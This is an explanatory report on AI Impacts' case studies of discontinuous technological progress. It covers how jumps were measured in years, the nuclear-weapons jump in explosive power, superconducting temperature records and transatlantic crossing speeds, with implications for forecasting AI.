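# AI Impacts' case studies of sudden technological progress: nuclear weapons, transatlantic flight and superconductors

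## How AI Impacts measured a technological jump

The discontinuous progress investigation is a collection of case studies of sudden technological progress. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the likely effects of human-level artificial intelligence, compiled it between 2015 and 2020. It covers 38 trends, including the power of explosives, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. For each trend, the researchers asked whether there had been a discontinuity, meaning a single development that took the trend far beyond what its past would suggest. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), gives the size of a discontinuity as the number of years by which the progress came earlier than an extrapolation of the old trend would have predicted.

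Management researchers had long used the word *discontinuity* more loosely. Tushman and Anderson, writing in 1986 and 1990, used it for innovations that depart from the usual incremental improvement, with examples from cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. Such innovations need not produce a leap in any measured quantity. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reviews this literature and concludes that no known result demonstrates a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. AI Impacts looked for leaps in performance with a simpler method, counting years without testing for statistical significance.

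Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and AI Impacts says it turned to AI when its founders saw how little research on it existed. The group wanted to know, among other things, how fast AI would develop near human level and how much notice people would get. Its project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* already included the search for jumps in other technologies. Hsu reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (2015) that the money came from Elon Musk.

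Grace (2015) gave a practical reason to search for past jumps in technology. If AI arrives through existing processes continuing, a forecaster can learn a lot from how fast performance is improving and how far it has to go. If progress is abrupt, those indicators are much less informative. A large discontinuity would also arguably make sudden shifts of power more likely and leave people less prepared. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) first uses history to estimate a base rate for jumps across technologies in general, then examines whether anything about AI justifies a higher figure.

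Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo are the case studies' primary authors, and many others contributed. Their methods varied until 2019, when they tried to make them consistent across the collection. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019.

### From a suggestion to a series of records

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have advanced suddenly. Some came from acquaintances and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, while others came from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs or from work on other cases. In August 2015 the group offered $50 to $500 for a good example, and guessed that one as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500 (AI Impacts, 2015). The ideal example would show more than twenty times the normal annual progress,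 in less than a year, on a broad metric. The offer closed in November 2016. At the end of 2019 the researchers had still not examined, or not finished examining, around fifty of the suggestions.

Each suggestion needed a metric, a quantity that could be tracked over time. One invention can affect many metrics. A better cotton gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton, might raise the pounds a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaned cotton or change the number of injuries, and a jump in one of these need not appear in the others. The researchers often collected several related trends for one invention, chosen largely by what data was available. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as those constructed to contain a jump, those remote from anything people care about (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square), and those closely related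 to a metric already known to jump.

AI Impacts also excluded the first step up from zero. The number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. At the past rate, that increase would represent infinitely many years of progress, as would the first unit of any new product.

The researchers used existing datasets or searched online until they thought they had found most of what was readily available. For each date, they recorded the best value they were confident of. If a source gave 10 to 12 units for 1909, they recorded 10. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. A low value just before a jump makes the jump look bigger, while a late date for the jump makes it look smaller, because the old trend would have produced more of the progress by then.

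### The calculation

A researcher then went through the series point by point. Each point assessed needs at least two earlier ones, because the calculation compares it with a past rate of progress. The new value is v₂, at date t₂, the last value before it is v₁, at date t₁, and the value at the start of the earlier trend is v₀, at date t₀. The trend need not start at the oldest record. If the values were flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose, a researcher assessing a point in 1992 might start the trend in 1967.

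If the earlier trend looks like a straight line, the calculation is:

r = (v₁ − v₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

J = (v₂ − v₁) ÷ r − (t₂ − t₁)

Here r is the average gain per year in the earlier trend, and J is the size of the jump in years. The first term of J is the time the old trend would have needed to produce the new gain, and the second, which is subtracted, is the time that actually passed. So if progress stops for a century and a single step then makes up exactly the century's missed progress, J is zero.

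If the earlier trend grew by a roughly constant percentage, the same calculation runs on logarithms:

g = (ln v₁ − ln v₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

J = (ln v₂ − ln v₁) ÷ g − (t₂ − t₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the average yearly increase in the logarithm of the value. The other symbols mean the same as before.

In AI Impacts' example of the linear case, the last record was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a development five years later reached 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years had passed, so the jump is 95 years.

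The exponential formula needs a starting value, which the example does not include. For illustration, this report assumes that the trend rose from 500 to 600 units over the fifty years before the last record, which matches the stated rate of 2 units a year. Then g is ln(600 ÷ 500) ÷ 50, or about 0.00365, which is growth of a little under 0.4 percent a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 units would take ln(800 ÷ 600) ÷ g, or about 79 years. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of about 74 years.

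For a rising trend, exponential extrapolation always equates a jump to fewer years of progress than linear extrapolation does. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage of a growing quantity, so the curve steepens after the last record and reaches the new value sooner than a straight line would. The difference between the two estimates increases with the size of the jump.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It does not report smaller jumps. The example is a moderate jump by either formula, although the linear formula puts it only five years below the threshold for a large one.

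### The judgements behind the number

The formulas are simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs. The researchers expected trends to be linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and usually did not look for a curve that fit better. They tended to treat a trend as linear if it did not bend upward. In ambiguous cases they leaned towards exponential, which makes the reported jumps smaller.

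Using a curve outside those two families can change the result. The SS Great Eastern, a passenger steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The researchers also lacked a full record of the world's largest ships, so they used the Royal Navy's ships of the line as a stand-in. They reasoned that the overall trend cannot have been much steeper than the Navy's, because the overall record can never fall below the Navy's, and three years before the Great Eastern the largest ship of any kind was only about 4 percent bigger than the Navy's largest. This is a sensible way to handle the missing data, but it doesn't determine which curve to use.

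AI Impacts calculates the past rate from only the first and last records of the chosen stretch, rather than fitting a line through all of them. In the illustration above, a starting value of 550 instead of 500 would halve the rate to 1 unit a year and turn the 95-year jump into a 195-year one, however many records lay in between. AI Impacts defends this shortcut on the ground that the researcher has already chosen a stretch that represents the trend fairly. The result therefore depends a good deal on that choice.

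The researchers also had a rule for when to treat a trend as having become faster. They kept the old trend after one jump and started a new one, at the third point, only after two jumps in a row. If the illustrative trend rises by a further 200 units in the next five years, this second step is compared with the earlier average of 300 units in 55 years. It counts as a jump of about 32 years, although it only repeats the pace of the first, so a single change of pace can produce two discontinuities. A third step of the same size is measured against a new trend of 40 units a year and scores zero.

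Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser was far taller than anything before it, and the next record, the Meidum Pyramid, also counts as a jump of more than a thousand years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) left Meidum out of the robust cases because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser.

A robust discontinuity is one that a researcher judged to be a clear departure from a well-formed trend. A filter like this is needed because sparse or noisy records easily produce enormous jumps. For example, two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but AI Impacts thinks this could easily be because it doesn't know about earlier machines. Grace used her own judgement rather than a formula, and wanted a larger jump where the earlier trend was more ambiguous. She kept 20 of the 88 discontinuities that the arithmetic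 produced, though another judge could reasonably have kept a somewhat different set.

The researchers took many figures from secondary sources, including Wikipedia for the heights of structures, and limited the time they spent on anomalies. AI Impacts expects the collection to contain many minor errors, partly because its staff kept finding and correcting them. Grace would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the ten events on her list of large robust discontinuities, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. That seems reasonable for jumps of several hundred or several thousand years, since a modest error in a record will not bring them near the 100-year threshold, but such an error could matter for a jump only just above it.

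### Why the frequencies are upper bounds

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, without a formal selection procedure, because they wanted to know how easy large discontinuities are to find and in what circumstances they arise. They found a large robust discontinuity in 32 percent of the trends, but this figure does not estimate the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one. AI Impacts says the collection can provide a loose upper bound for similar trends. That bound also needs some care, because the records for some trends cover only a limited period and may miss jumps outside it.

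Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of those, or 4 of the 50, would pass as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter test. His sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his measurements are weaker because he relied on quick impressions rather than series of records.

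In a reply to Sempere, someone who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation describes the selection of technologies as a funnel. Somebody suggests a technology, a first look shows whether it is promising, and researchers collect data and do calculations only if it is. The 32 percent is the share of promising candidates that survived to the end. The reply also points out that some entries on Sempere's list, such as robotics, are fields containing many technologies. A jump somewhere in robotics is weak evidence about the chance of a jump in any particular part of it.

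An upper bound can still support the argument that jumps are uncommon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on the risks of advanced AI, cites the investigation to support the claim that large discontinuous jumps are rare in highly optimized domains. About two thirds of the trends that AI Impacts examined had no large robust discontinuity, even though the researchers had looked for trends that did. A random set of similar trends should have fewer such discontinuities, but the case studies don't show how many fewer.

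## Evidence from physical measurements: nuclear explosives and superconductors

Two of the ten events on Grace's list of large robust discontinuities are jumps in a physical property: the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the temperature below which a material conducts electricity without resistance. Both jumps are much larger than any likely measurement error. The choice between a straight line and an exponential curve does not change the conclusion about explosives, but it matters a good deal for superconductors.

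### Explosive power per kilogram

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. The series begins with gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, and reaches 1.85 in 1942 with hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before nuclear weapons. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, has a factor of about 4,500.

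With exponential extrapolation, the formulas from the previous section give:

g = ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 ≈ 0.00115

J = ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ g − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

Explosives had been improving by about 0.11 percent a year, a rate at which their power doubles every six centuries. With linear extrapolation:

r = (1.85 − 0.5) ÷ 1,142 ≈ 0.00118

J = (4,500 − 1.85) ÷ r − 3 ≈ 3.8 million years

AI Impacts treats the trend as exponential and rounds the answer to seven thousand years. Either way, the discontinuity is very large.

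The series has only five points before Fat Man, and the researchers knowingly left out many improvements between 800 and 1942. They argue that these omissions don't matter because the calculation uses only the first and last points of the old trend. Gunpowder is the earliest known explosive, and they checked that nothing before Fat Man had a higher factor than hexanitrobenzene. A missing explosive could change the result only if it suggested a different trend, which they think is unlikely because the early explosives they know of all score around 1 to 3. The jump is still more than three thousand years if gunpowder is left out.

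The argument holds even if the estimate of the old trend is far off. For the jump to equal less than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, explosives would have had to improve by almost 8 percent a year. At that rate, the progress from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene would have taken 17 years instead of 1,142.

The result also holds despite measurement problems. An explosive has no single relative effectiveness factor, because the comparison with TNT depends on the kind of damage measured, but even doubling the 1942 figure leaves a jump of about 4,050 years. The comparison also slightly understates the change, because the figure for Fat Man is based on the mass of the whole bomb, while the figures for chemical explosives are based on the mass of the explosive alone.

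### What the explosions cost

More energy per kilogram doesn't necessarily mean more energy per dollar. AI Impacts also looked at cost, because some theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement much more firmly for cost-effectiveness than for explosive density. Its estimates, in 2014 dollars, are as follows.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
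| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average cost | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons in a US plan of 2013 | $400 |

The marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb. The average cost spreads the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. That is about $20 billion for 180,000 tons of TNT equivalent, so on these figures the first nuclear weapons were not a cheap source of explosive power.

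The evidence is weak, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, while the nuclear figures cover complete bombs. A conventional bomb would cost as much per ton of TNT equivalent as an additional nuclear bomb if casing, fuse and assembly added 60 percent to the price of its TNT. The price of the additional nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote in which, just before take-off, an admiral asked Charles Sweeney, the pilot who dropped Fat Man, whether he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney answered about $25 million ($335 million in 2014 dollars).

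AI Impacts dates the chemical prices to 1920, but the congressional hearings it cites concerned a bill of 1918. Those hearings gave a range of 10 to 15.5 cents a pound for ammonium nitrate. The $5,600 figure corresponds to the bottom of that range, and the top would give about $8,700. The comparison also leaves out delivery, although one aircraft could carry a single bomb equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

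AI Impacts could not calculate a discontinuity in cost because it had no long series of prices, but its figures rule out a jump as large as the one in explosive power. Fat Man was about 2,400 times as powerful per kilogram as hexanitrobenzene. For cost-effectiveness to have improved by the same factor, conventional bombs would have had to cost about $40 million per ton of TNT equivalent. It is unclear from the data whether early nuclear bombs were somewhat cheaper or more expensive than that conventional alternative. The $400 figure suggests that they eventually became much cheaper, although it is very approximate and some of the weapons in the plan may have been refurbished rather than new.

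### Why the first nuclear weapons were so powerful

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offered two explanations that work together. The first is a natural gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear sources. Chemical energy comes from the electromagnetic force, and nuclear energy from the much stronger force that binds atomic nuclei. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical source in her table, stores 142. The weakest nuclear source, the radioactive decay of tritium, stores about 584,000, and uranium stores about 80 million. She found nothing between hydrogen and tritium, which differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

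But a more powerful source of energy does not guarantee a jump. Grace's counterexample is the car with a turbojet engine. Jet cars could in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first ones to take the lead were only a little faster, and the gap widened later. People may introduce a new technology while it still works badly. Nuclear weapons could have developed the same way, with a first bomb about as strong as TNT and rapid improvement afterwards.

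Her second explanation is that such weak first weapons were impossible. A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, which does not get going below a critical mass. On this view, even a tiny research effort kept up for centuries would have produced no nuclear weapons for a long time, and then powerful ones.

The second explanation matters more than the size of the energy gap might suggest. Fat Man released roughly 20,000 megajoules per kilogram of total mass, which is inside the gap and less than a thousandth of the figure for uranium. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1960 the best explosives were 5 million times as potent as TNT. So the first nuclear weapons used their energy source badly, as the first jet cars did. But a bad nuclear weapon was still thousands of times better than the best chemical explosive, and the gap between the energy sources cannot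 by itself explain why there were no worse ones.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, which is within the range of large conventional explosions. Somebody replied that Grace had meant energy per kilogram. The Davy Crockett was also small, so by that measure it looks much more like other nuclear weapons, and its low total yield doesn't fill the gap in the trend. The person replying conceded that the matter was less simple than it had looked, and asked whether a weak weapon would have been significantly easier for the United States to make. If it would have been just as hard, nobody would have built it first, and as far as the trend is concerned it might as well have been impossible. The exchange ended without an answer.

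Grace also offers two explanations, which she calls speculative, for the heavy spending on the bomb. The lack of weak versions may have encouraged it. Someone who can buy toothpaste only by the bucket may sensibly buy a bucket, even though it would be a bad deal if small tubes were on sale. The war may also have made speed valuable, so that the United States kept paying for faster development until the bombs were only about as cost-effective as older weapons. That would explain why the cost estimates are roughly equal. Her account still depends on the coincidence that fission was discovered just before the war. Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, the year the largest war in history began.

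### The chain reaction and the analogy with AI

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually mean a different kind of sudden change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used the example of a nuclear pile, an assembly of material that undergoes fission. Adding material has little effect until the pile reaches its critical mass, and then the reaction runs much faster than its builders can act. By analogy, an AI system might improve slowly until it was good enough to improve itself, and then improve very quickly. Grace points out that this describes how a single pile behaves, and has nothing to do with the historical jump in the power of explosives. Older explosives also depended on chain reactions, though these were chemical.

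She also argues that the behaviour of a pile explains very little of the historical jump. Nobody knew that concentrating this material mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if feeble weapons had been possible and explosives had improved steadily over those seven years, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

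This is slightly at odds with the explanation Grace gave a month later, in which the critical mass matters a lot. Both can be true if the critical mass explains why the gain came in a single step, and the energy of nuclear reactions explains why it was so large and would have been abrupt anyway. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the move from chemical to nuclear energy. A reader convinced by the comparison with a nuclear pile therefore has an argument about self-improvement, but the 6,800-year figure does not strengthen it.

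### Superconductors up to 1987

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the record for the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. Temperatures are given in kelvin (K), which start at absolute zero; water freezes at 273 K. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at about 4.2 K. Niobium compounds raised the record to 16 K in 1941 and 23.2 K in 1973, after which it did not rise for thirteen years.

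By then many physicists expected little further increase. AI Impacts repeats the common account that BCS theory, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, apparently set an upper limit of about 30 K. In the theory's usual form, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025) describes a paper in which Cohen and Anderson argued that this mechanism could give critical temperatures of only about 10 K. Their view became popular, and by 1986 the common belief was that the mechanism could not exceed 30 to 40 K. According to *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), many people had once thought that a complete theory should predict a limit of around 30 K. Experimental results seemed to support this limit. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* reports that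 none of the many superconductors discovered between 1964 and 1986 exceeded it.

Physicists expected the limit, but BCS theory does not strictly imply it. In *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures*, Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues (2015) state that the theory puts no bound on the critical temperature. They found superconductivity at 203 K in a compound of hydrogen and sulfur, and evidence that crystal vibrations caused it.

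In 1986, Bednorz and Müller found superconductivity in LaBaCuO4, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, for which AI Impacts lists a critical temperature of 35 K. A related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K in 1987. That is above nitrogen's boiling point of 77 K, so liquid nitrogen could replace the much less accessible liquid helium as a coolant. The discovery of these ceramics, known as cuprates, owed little to the earlier proposals for raising the critical temperature.

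AI Impacts treats the record as linear and finds four jumps of at least 10 years. The last column of the table below gives the result of an exponential extrapolation from the same records.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Linear jump | Exponential jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | NbN | 16 K | 14 years | 2 years |
| 1986 | LaBaCuO4 | 35 K | 26 years | 2 years |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | 93 K | 140 years | 33 years |
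| 1987 | BiCaSrCu2O9 | 105 K | 10 years | under 3 years |

For YBa2Cu3O7, the linear calculation starts from the rise between 1911 and 1986:

r = (35 − 4.15) ÷ 75.2 ≈ 0.41 K a year

J = (93 − 35) ÷ r − 1 ≈ 140 years

The exponential calculation uses the same two records:

g = ln(35 ÷ 4.15) ÷ 75.2 ≈ 0.0284

J = ln(93 ÷ 35) ÷ g − 1 ≈ 33 years

YBa2Cu3O7 is a large discontinuity by one method and a moderate one by the other, while the other three jumps fall below 10 years and drop off the list. In their working figures, the researchers gave the linear trend a weight of 65 percent and the exponential trend 35 percent. The ordinary weighted average is 103 years, barely enough for a large discontinuity.

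A linear trend fits the superconductor temperature records better than an exponential one, at least for the period before the cuprates. A straight line from the 1911 record to the 1973 record gives 10.0 K in 1930 and 13.3 K in 1941, when the actual records were 9.3 K and 16 K. An exponential curve between the same endpoints gives 7.0 K and 9.5 K. This comparison supports AI Impacts' choice of a linear trend, though it is a weak test because it uses only two intermediate points.

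One could also treat the two cuprates of 1986 and 1987 as a single discovery. The jump from 23.2 K in 1973 to 93 K in 1987 is then 215 years ahead of the slower trend that ended in 1973 if that trend is linear, and 37 years ahead if it is exponential. Splitting the discovery into two steps therefore makes the linear jump look smaller but hardly affects the exponential one.

### Whether progress stayed fast

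AI Impacts also reports a marked change of pace with YBa2Cu3O7, from 0.41 K a year to 5.7 K a year. The second figure is the average rate from 1986 to the last record in its data, the 203 K of 2015:

(203 − 35) ÷ 29.5 ≈ 5.7 K a year

That rate depends on the hydrogen–sulfur result, which differs from the earlier records in the pressure used. According to *Superconductivity of Tellurium Polyhydride with Tc above 90K* (2026), the material reached 203 K at 155 gigapascals. This is about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure.

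At ordinary pressure, by contrast, the record rose from 35 K in 1986 to 133 K in 1993, with the mercury-containing cuprate HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ. That is 14 K a year, much faster than AI Impacts' figure. The record was still 133 K in 2015, which makes the average since 1986 about 3.3 K a year. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* contains an extrapolation of the early growth in cuprates, by which a room-temperature superconductor would have arrived in 2010.

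The record at ordinary pressure finally rose to 151 K in 2026. In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) at the University of Houston raised the critical temperature of the same mercury cuprate by squeezing it between diamonds. Physicists had known since the 1990s that pressure has this effect; the material reaches 164 K at 31 gigapascals. The new step was to cool the squeezed sample to 4.2 K and release the pressure very quickly. If the pressure comes off slowly, the atoms relax into their normal arrangement. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, a fast release can trap them in a temporary state with many small defects, which appear to preserve the higher critical temperature.

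In the successful runs at 4.2 K, the samples kept critical temperatures of 147 to 151 K after the team released the pressure. In a run at 77 K, the critical temperature afterward was only 139 K. Another sample showed a drop in resistance at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce it and does not count it as the record.

The trapped state degrades when it warms. Deng and colleagues kept one sample at 77 K for three days with little loss, but warming another to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K. A sample they removed from the press for magnetic tests had a critical temperature of about 140 K. The tests showed that most of the sample was superconducting, not just a few thin threads. Because the material partly loses its record property at room temperature, it is a less solid advance than YBa2Cu3O7 was.

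If the 151 K figure is correct, the record rose 18 K in the 33 years after 1993, or about 0.55 K a year. That is close to the rate of 0.41 K a year before the cuprates, though the similarity may be a coincidence because the whole gain came in a single step after a long pause. There is no sign at ordinary pressure of a lasting rate of 5.7 K a year, but the gain from the jump did last. If the record had kept rising by 0.41 K a year from 1986, it would have been about 51 K in 2026 and would not have reached 93 K until about 2127.

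Superconductors under extreme pressure have continued to improve quickly. Lanthanum hydride, LaH10, reached 250 to 260 K in 2019. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that starts to become superconducting at up to 298 K (25 °C) at 260 gigapascals. They saw the resistance fall to zero in two samples, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as it should in a superconductor. The samples were too small for the usual test of whether the material expels a magnetic field.

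If the series ends with this record, the average increase since 1986 is about 6.6 K a year, somewhat above AI Impacts' 5.7. But the series starts with LaBaCuO4 at ordinary pressure and ends with a speck of hydride at 260 gigapascals, so it combines progress in finding better superconductors with progress in making and testing materials under enormous pressure. The role of theory also differed, because calculations had predicted a high critical temperature for the lanthanum–scandium compound before anyone made it, whereas the cuprates surprised researchers.

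## Evidence from travel records: crossing the Atlantic by ship, aircraft and missile

The first non-stop flight, in 1919, and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, produced two more of the ten large robust discontinuities, both in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft and rockets had been getting faster for years, and each beat the existing record by a wide margin as soon as it could cross the ocean. Unlike nuclear weapons, neither depended on a newly discovered physical effect.

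### The quality of the records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* tracks the highest average speed, in knots (nautical miles per hour), of any crossing that carried a person or very probably could have delivered one alive. Using speed instead of time roughly corrects for differences in route length.

The fastest crossings the researchers found between Columbus and 1841 came from SlaveVoyages, a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages, to which they added the distances between ports. Only three voyages set records, and all three were so fast that AI Impacts suspects errors, or unusual ships or circumstances. If the ships were unusual, ships outside the slave trade probably made fast crossings too, and the database would not include them. The researchers therefore did not look for jumps in this period.

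The records from 1841 to 1909 are much better. They all come from Wikipedia's list for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title of the fastest passenger liner in regular Atlantic service. Shipping companies competed for the title, and the series has 56 records in 68 years. Historians compiled the lists afterwards from company archives and press reports, and they disagree about a few voyages. Another type of ship may have been faster than the liners.

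The series has only eight records from 1919 to 1974, all set by aircraft and gathered from scattered sources. The researchers stopped when moderate searching found nothing new, but they missed at least one record between 1919 and 1937, a period for which the series has no entries. In June 1931, Wiley Post and Harold Gatty flew from Newfoundland to an airfield near Chester in England in 15 hours 48 minutes, going farther than the flyers of 1919 in slightly less time. Leaving out their flight makes little difference to the measured jumps, which depend only on the first and last records of each trend.

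### The flight of 1919

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from St John's in Newfoundland to Clifden in Ireland in just under 16 hours. Their aircraft was a Vickers Vimy, a wartime bomber with extra fuel tanks in place of its bomb racks. AI Impacts gives their average speed as 106 knots. The previous record was 26.06 knots, set by the liner Mauretania in 1909, and the liner trend starts in 1841 at 10.98 knots. With linear extrapolation:

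r = (26.06 − 10.98) ÷ 68.1 ≈ 0.221 knots a year

J = (106 − 26.06) ÷ r − 9.7 ≈ 351 years

With exponential extrapolation:

g = ln(26.06 ÷ 10.98) ÷ 68.1 ≈ 0.0127

J = ln(106 ÷ 26.06) ÷ g − 9.7 ≈ 101 years

The exponential result is so close to 100 years that small changes in the data can push it below that mark. The usual figures for the flight, 1,890 miles in 15 hours 57 minutes, give a speed of 103 knots, which lowers the result to 99 years. The liner trend also starts with an eastbound voyage and ends with a westbound one, and westbound ships travel against the Gulf Stream and the prevailing weather. Starting the trend from the best westbound voyage of 1841, at 9.78 knots, gives a jump of 326 years with a straight line and 88 with an exponential curve.

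The liner records up to 1909 fit the exponential curve better. The curve gives 14.5 knots for 1863 and 18.9 for 1884, close to the actual records of 14.46 and 18.56, while the straight line gives 15.8 and 20.4. Later liners fit the straight line. Extended to 1952, it gives 35.5 knots, almost exactly what the liner United States achieved that year, while the exponential curve gives about 45. A forecaster in 1919 would have had only the earlier records, so the figure of 351 years overstates the case for calling the jump large. The jump was still an obvious break with the past, since no passenger liner has ever gone much faster than a third of the Vimy's speed.

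### The other jumps in the passenger series

The series contains six other jumps of at least 10 years. AI Impacts used the exponential figure for Columbus and the linear figure for the rest.

| Year | Crossing | Knots | Linear jump | Exponential jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | about 2,200 years | 1,465 years |
| 1884 | Oregon, a liner | 18.6 | 10 years | 8 years |
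| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, an airliner | 174 | 19 years | 14 years |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, an airliner | 288 | 25 years | 12 years |
| 1973 | Concorde, a supersonic airliner | 1,035 | 19 years | none |
| 1974 | SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft | 1,569 | 21 years | 7 years |

Grace did not count any of these as robust. The trend before Columbus's second voyage consists of an estimate of 2.72 knots for the year 999 and his first voyage, at 3.29 knots. No new technology appeared between his two voyages. AI Impacts suggests other possible explanations for the faster second crossing: crossing times varied by chance, the crew had gained experience, and Columbus was now intending to reach the place where he landed.

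The Oregon's jump is barely 10 years, and the ship broke its own record, set two weeks earlier in the opposite direction. The Condor and the Constellation flew soon after the switch from ships to aircraft, when there were too few records to establish a new trend.

The data has a fifteen-year gap before Concorde. AI Impacts argues that missing records cannot explain Concorde's jump in speed unless another supersonic aircraft had already crossed. The fastest subsonic crossing, made in 1979 by an aircraft dating from 1965, was much slower than Concorde's. Even if that aircraft had set its record in 1965, Concorde would still be about twenty years ahead of the linear trend. But aircraft speeds over the Atlantic more than tripled between 1937 and 1958, and if that growth is exponential, Concorde was about two years behind the trend.

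### Airspeed without the ocean

Speed records that don't require an ocean crossing look much smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds a single jump. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The records had been rising by about 15.8 miles per hour a year, so the jump equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace counts it as robust, but measured against an exponential trend it would be only about 3 years of progress. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year before this flight and 129 from then until 1965.

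The airspeed records differ from the Atlantic records partly because people set them more often. There were 60 airspeed records in the 52 years before the Fairey Delta 2, but only eight aircraft records over the Atlantic in 55 years. AI Impacts thinks that people paid less attention to crossing speed in the age of flight than the liner companies had. The 1979 subsonic record seems to have been an unplanned attempt, in a type of aircraft that could have set it years earlier. AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the idea that jumps occur in metrics people care less about.

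That may help to explain the moderate jumps after 1919, but not the 1919 flight itself. The liner records before it are dense, and they don't omit a faster liner from the decade in between, because the Mauretania remained the fastest until 1929. There was also plenty of interest in flying the Atlantic. In April 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, offered £10,000 for the first crossing by aeroplane within 72 hours.

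### Range as a threshold

Grace attributes the jump to how far aircraft could fly. A technology's speed counts in the Atlantic record only once it has enough range to cross the ocean.

The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, the Wright Flyer of 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour (26 knots), the same as the Mauretania's average in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. This comparison favours the Flyer, because it sets a brief top speed against an average over thousands of miles. Grace thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead at all if the speeds are measured in the same way. The first entry in the airspeed series, for 1903, is only 6.8 miles per hour.

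By 1919 the Vimy could average 106 knots. Between the two machines, aircraft had gained about 5 knots a year, while liners gained about 0.2. None of this affected the Atlantic record at first, because early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Grace puts the range needed at about 1,600 miles, which is roughly right in nautical miles, since Alcock and Brown's flight of 1,890 ordinary miles was about 1,640 nautical miles. Once an aircraft could fly that far, the record jumped to reflect nearly sixteen years of improvement in speed.

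If aircraft had been able to cross the Atlantic from the start, the speed record would have risen by about 5 knots a year. Liners took more than twenty years to gain 5 knots, so AI Impacts would still have found a moderate jump or two, but not one of 351 years, before treating the faster pace as a new trend.

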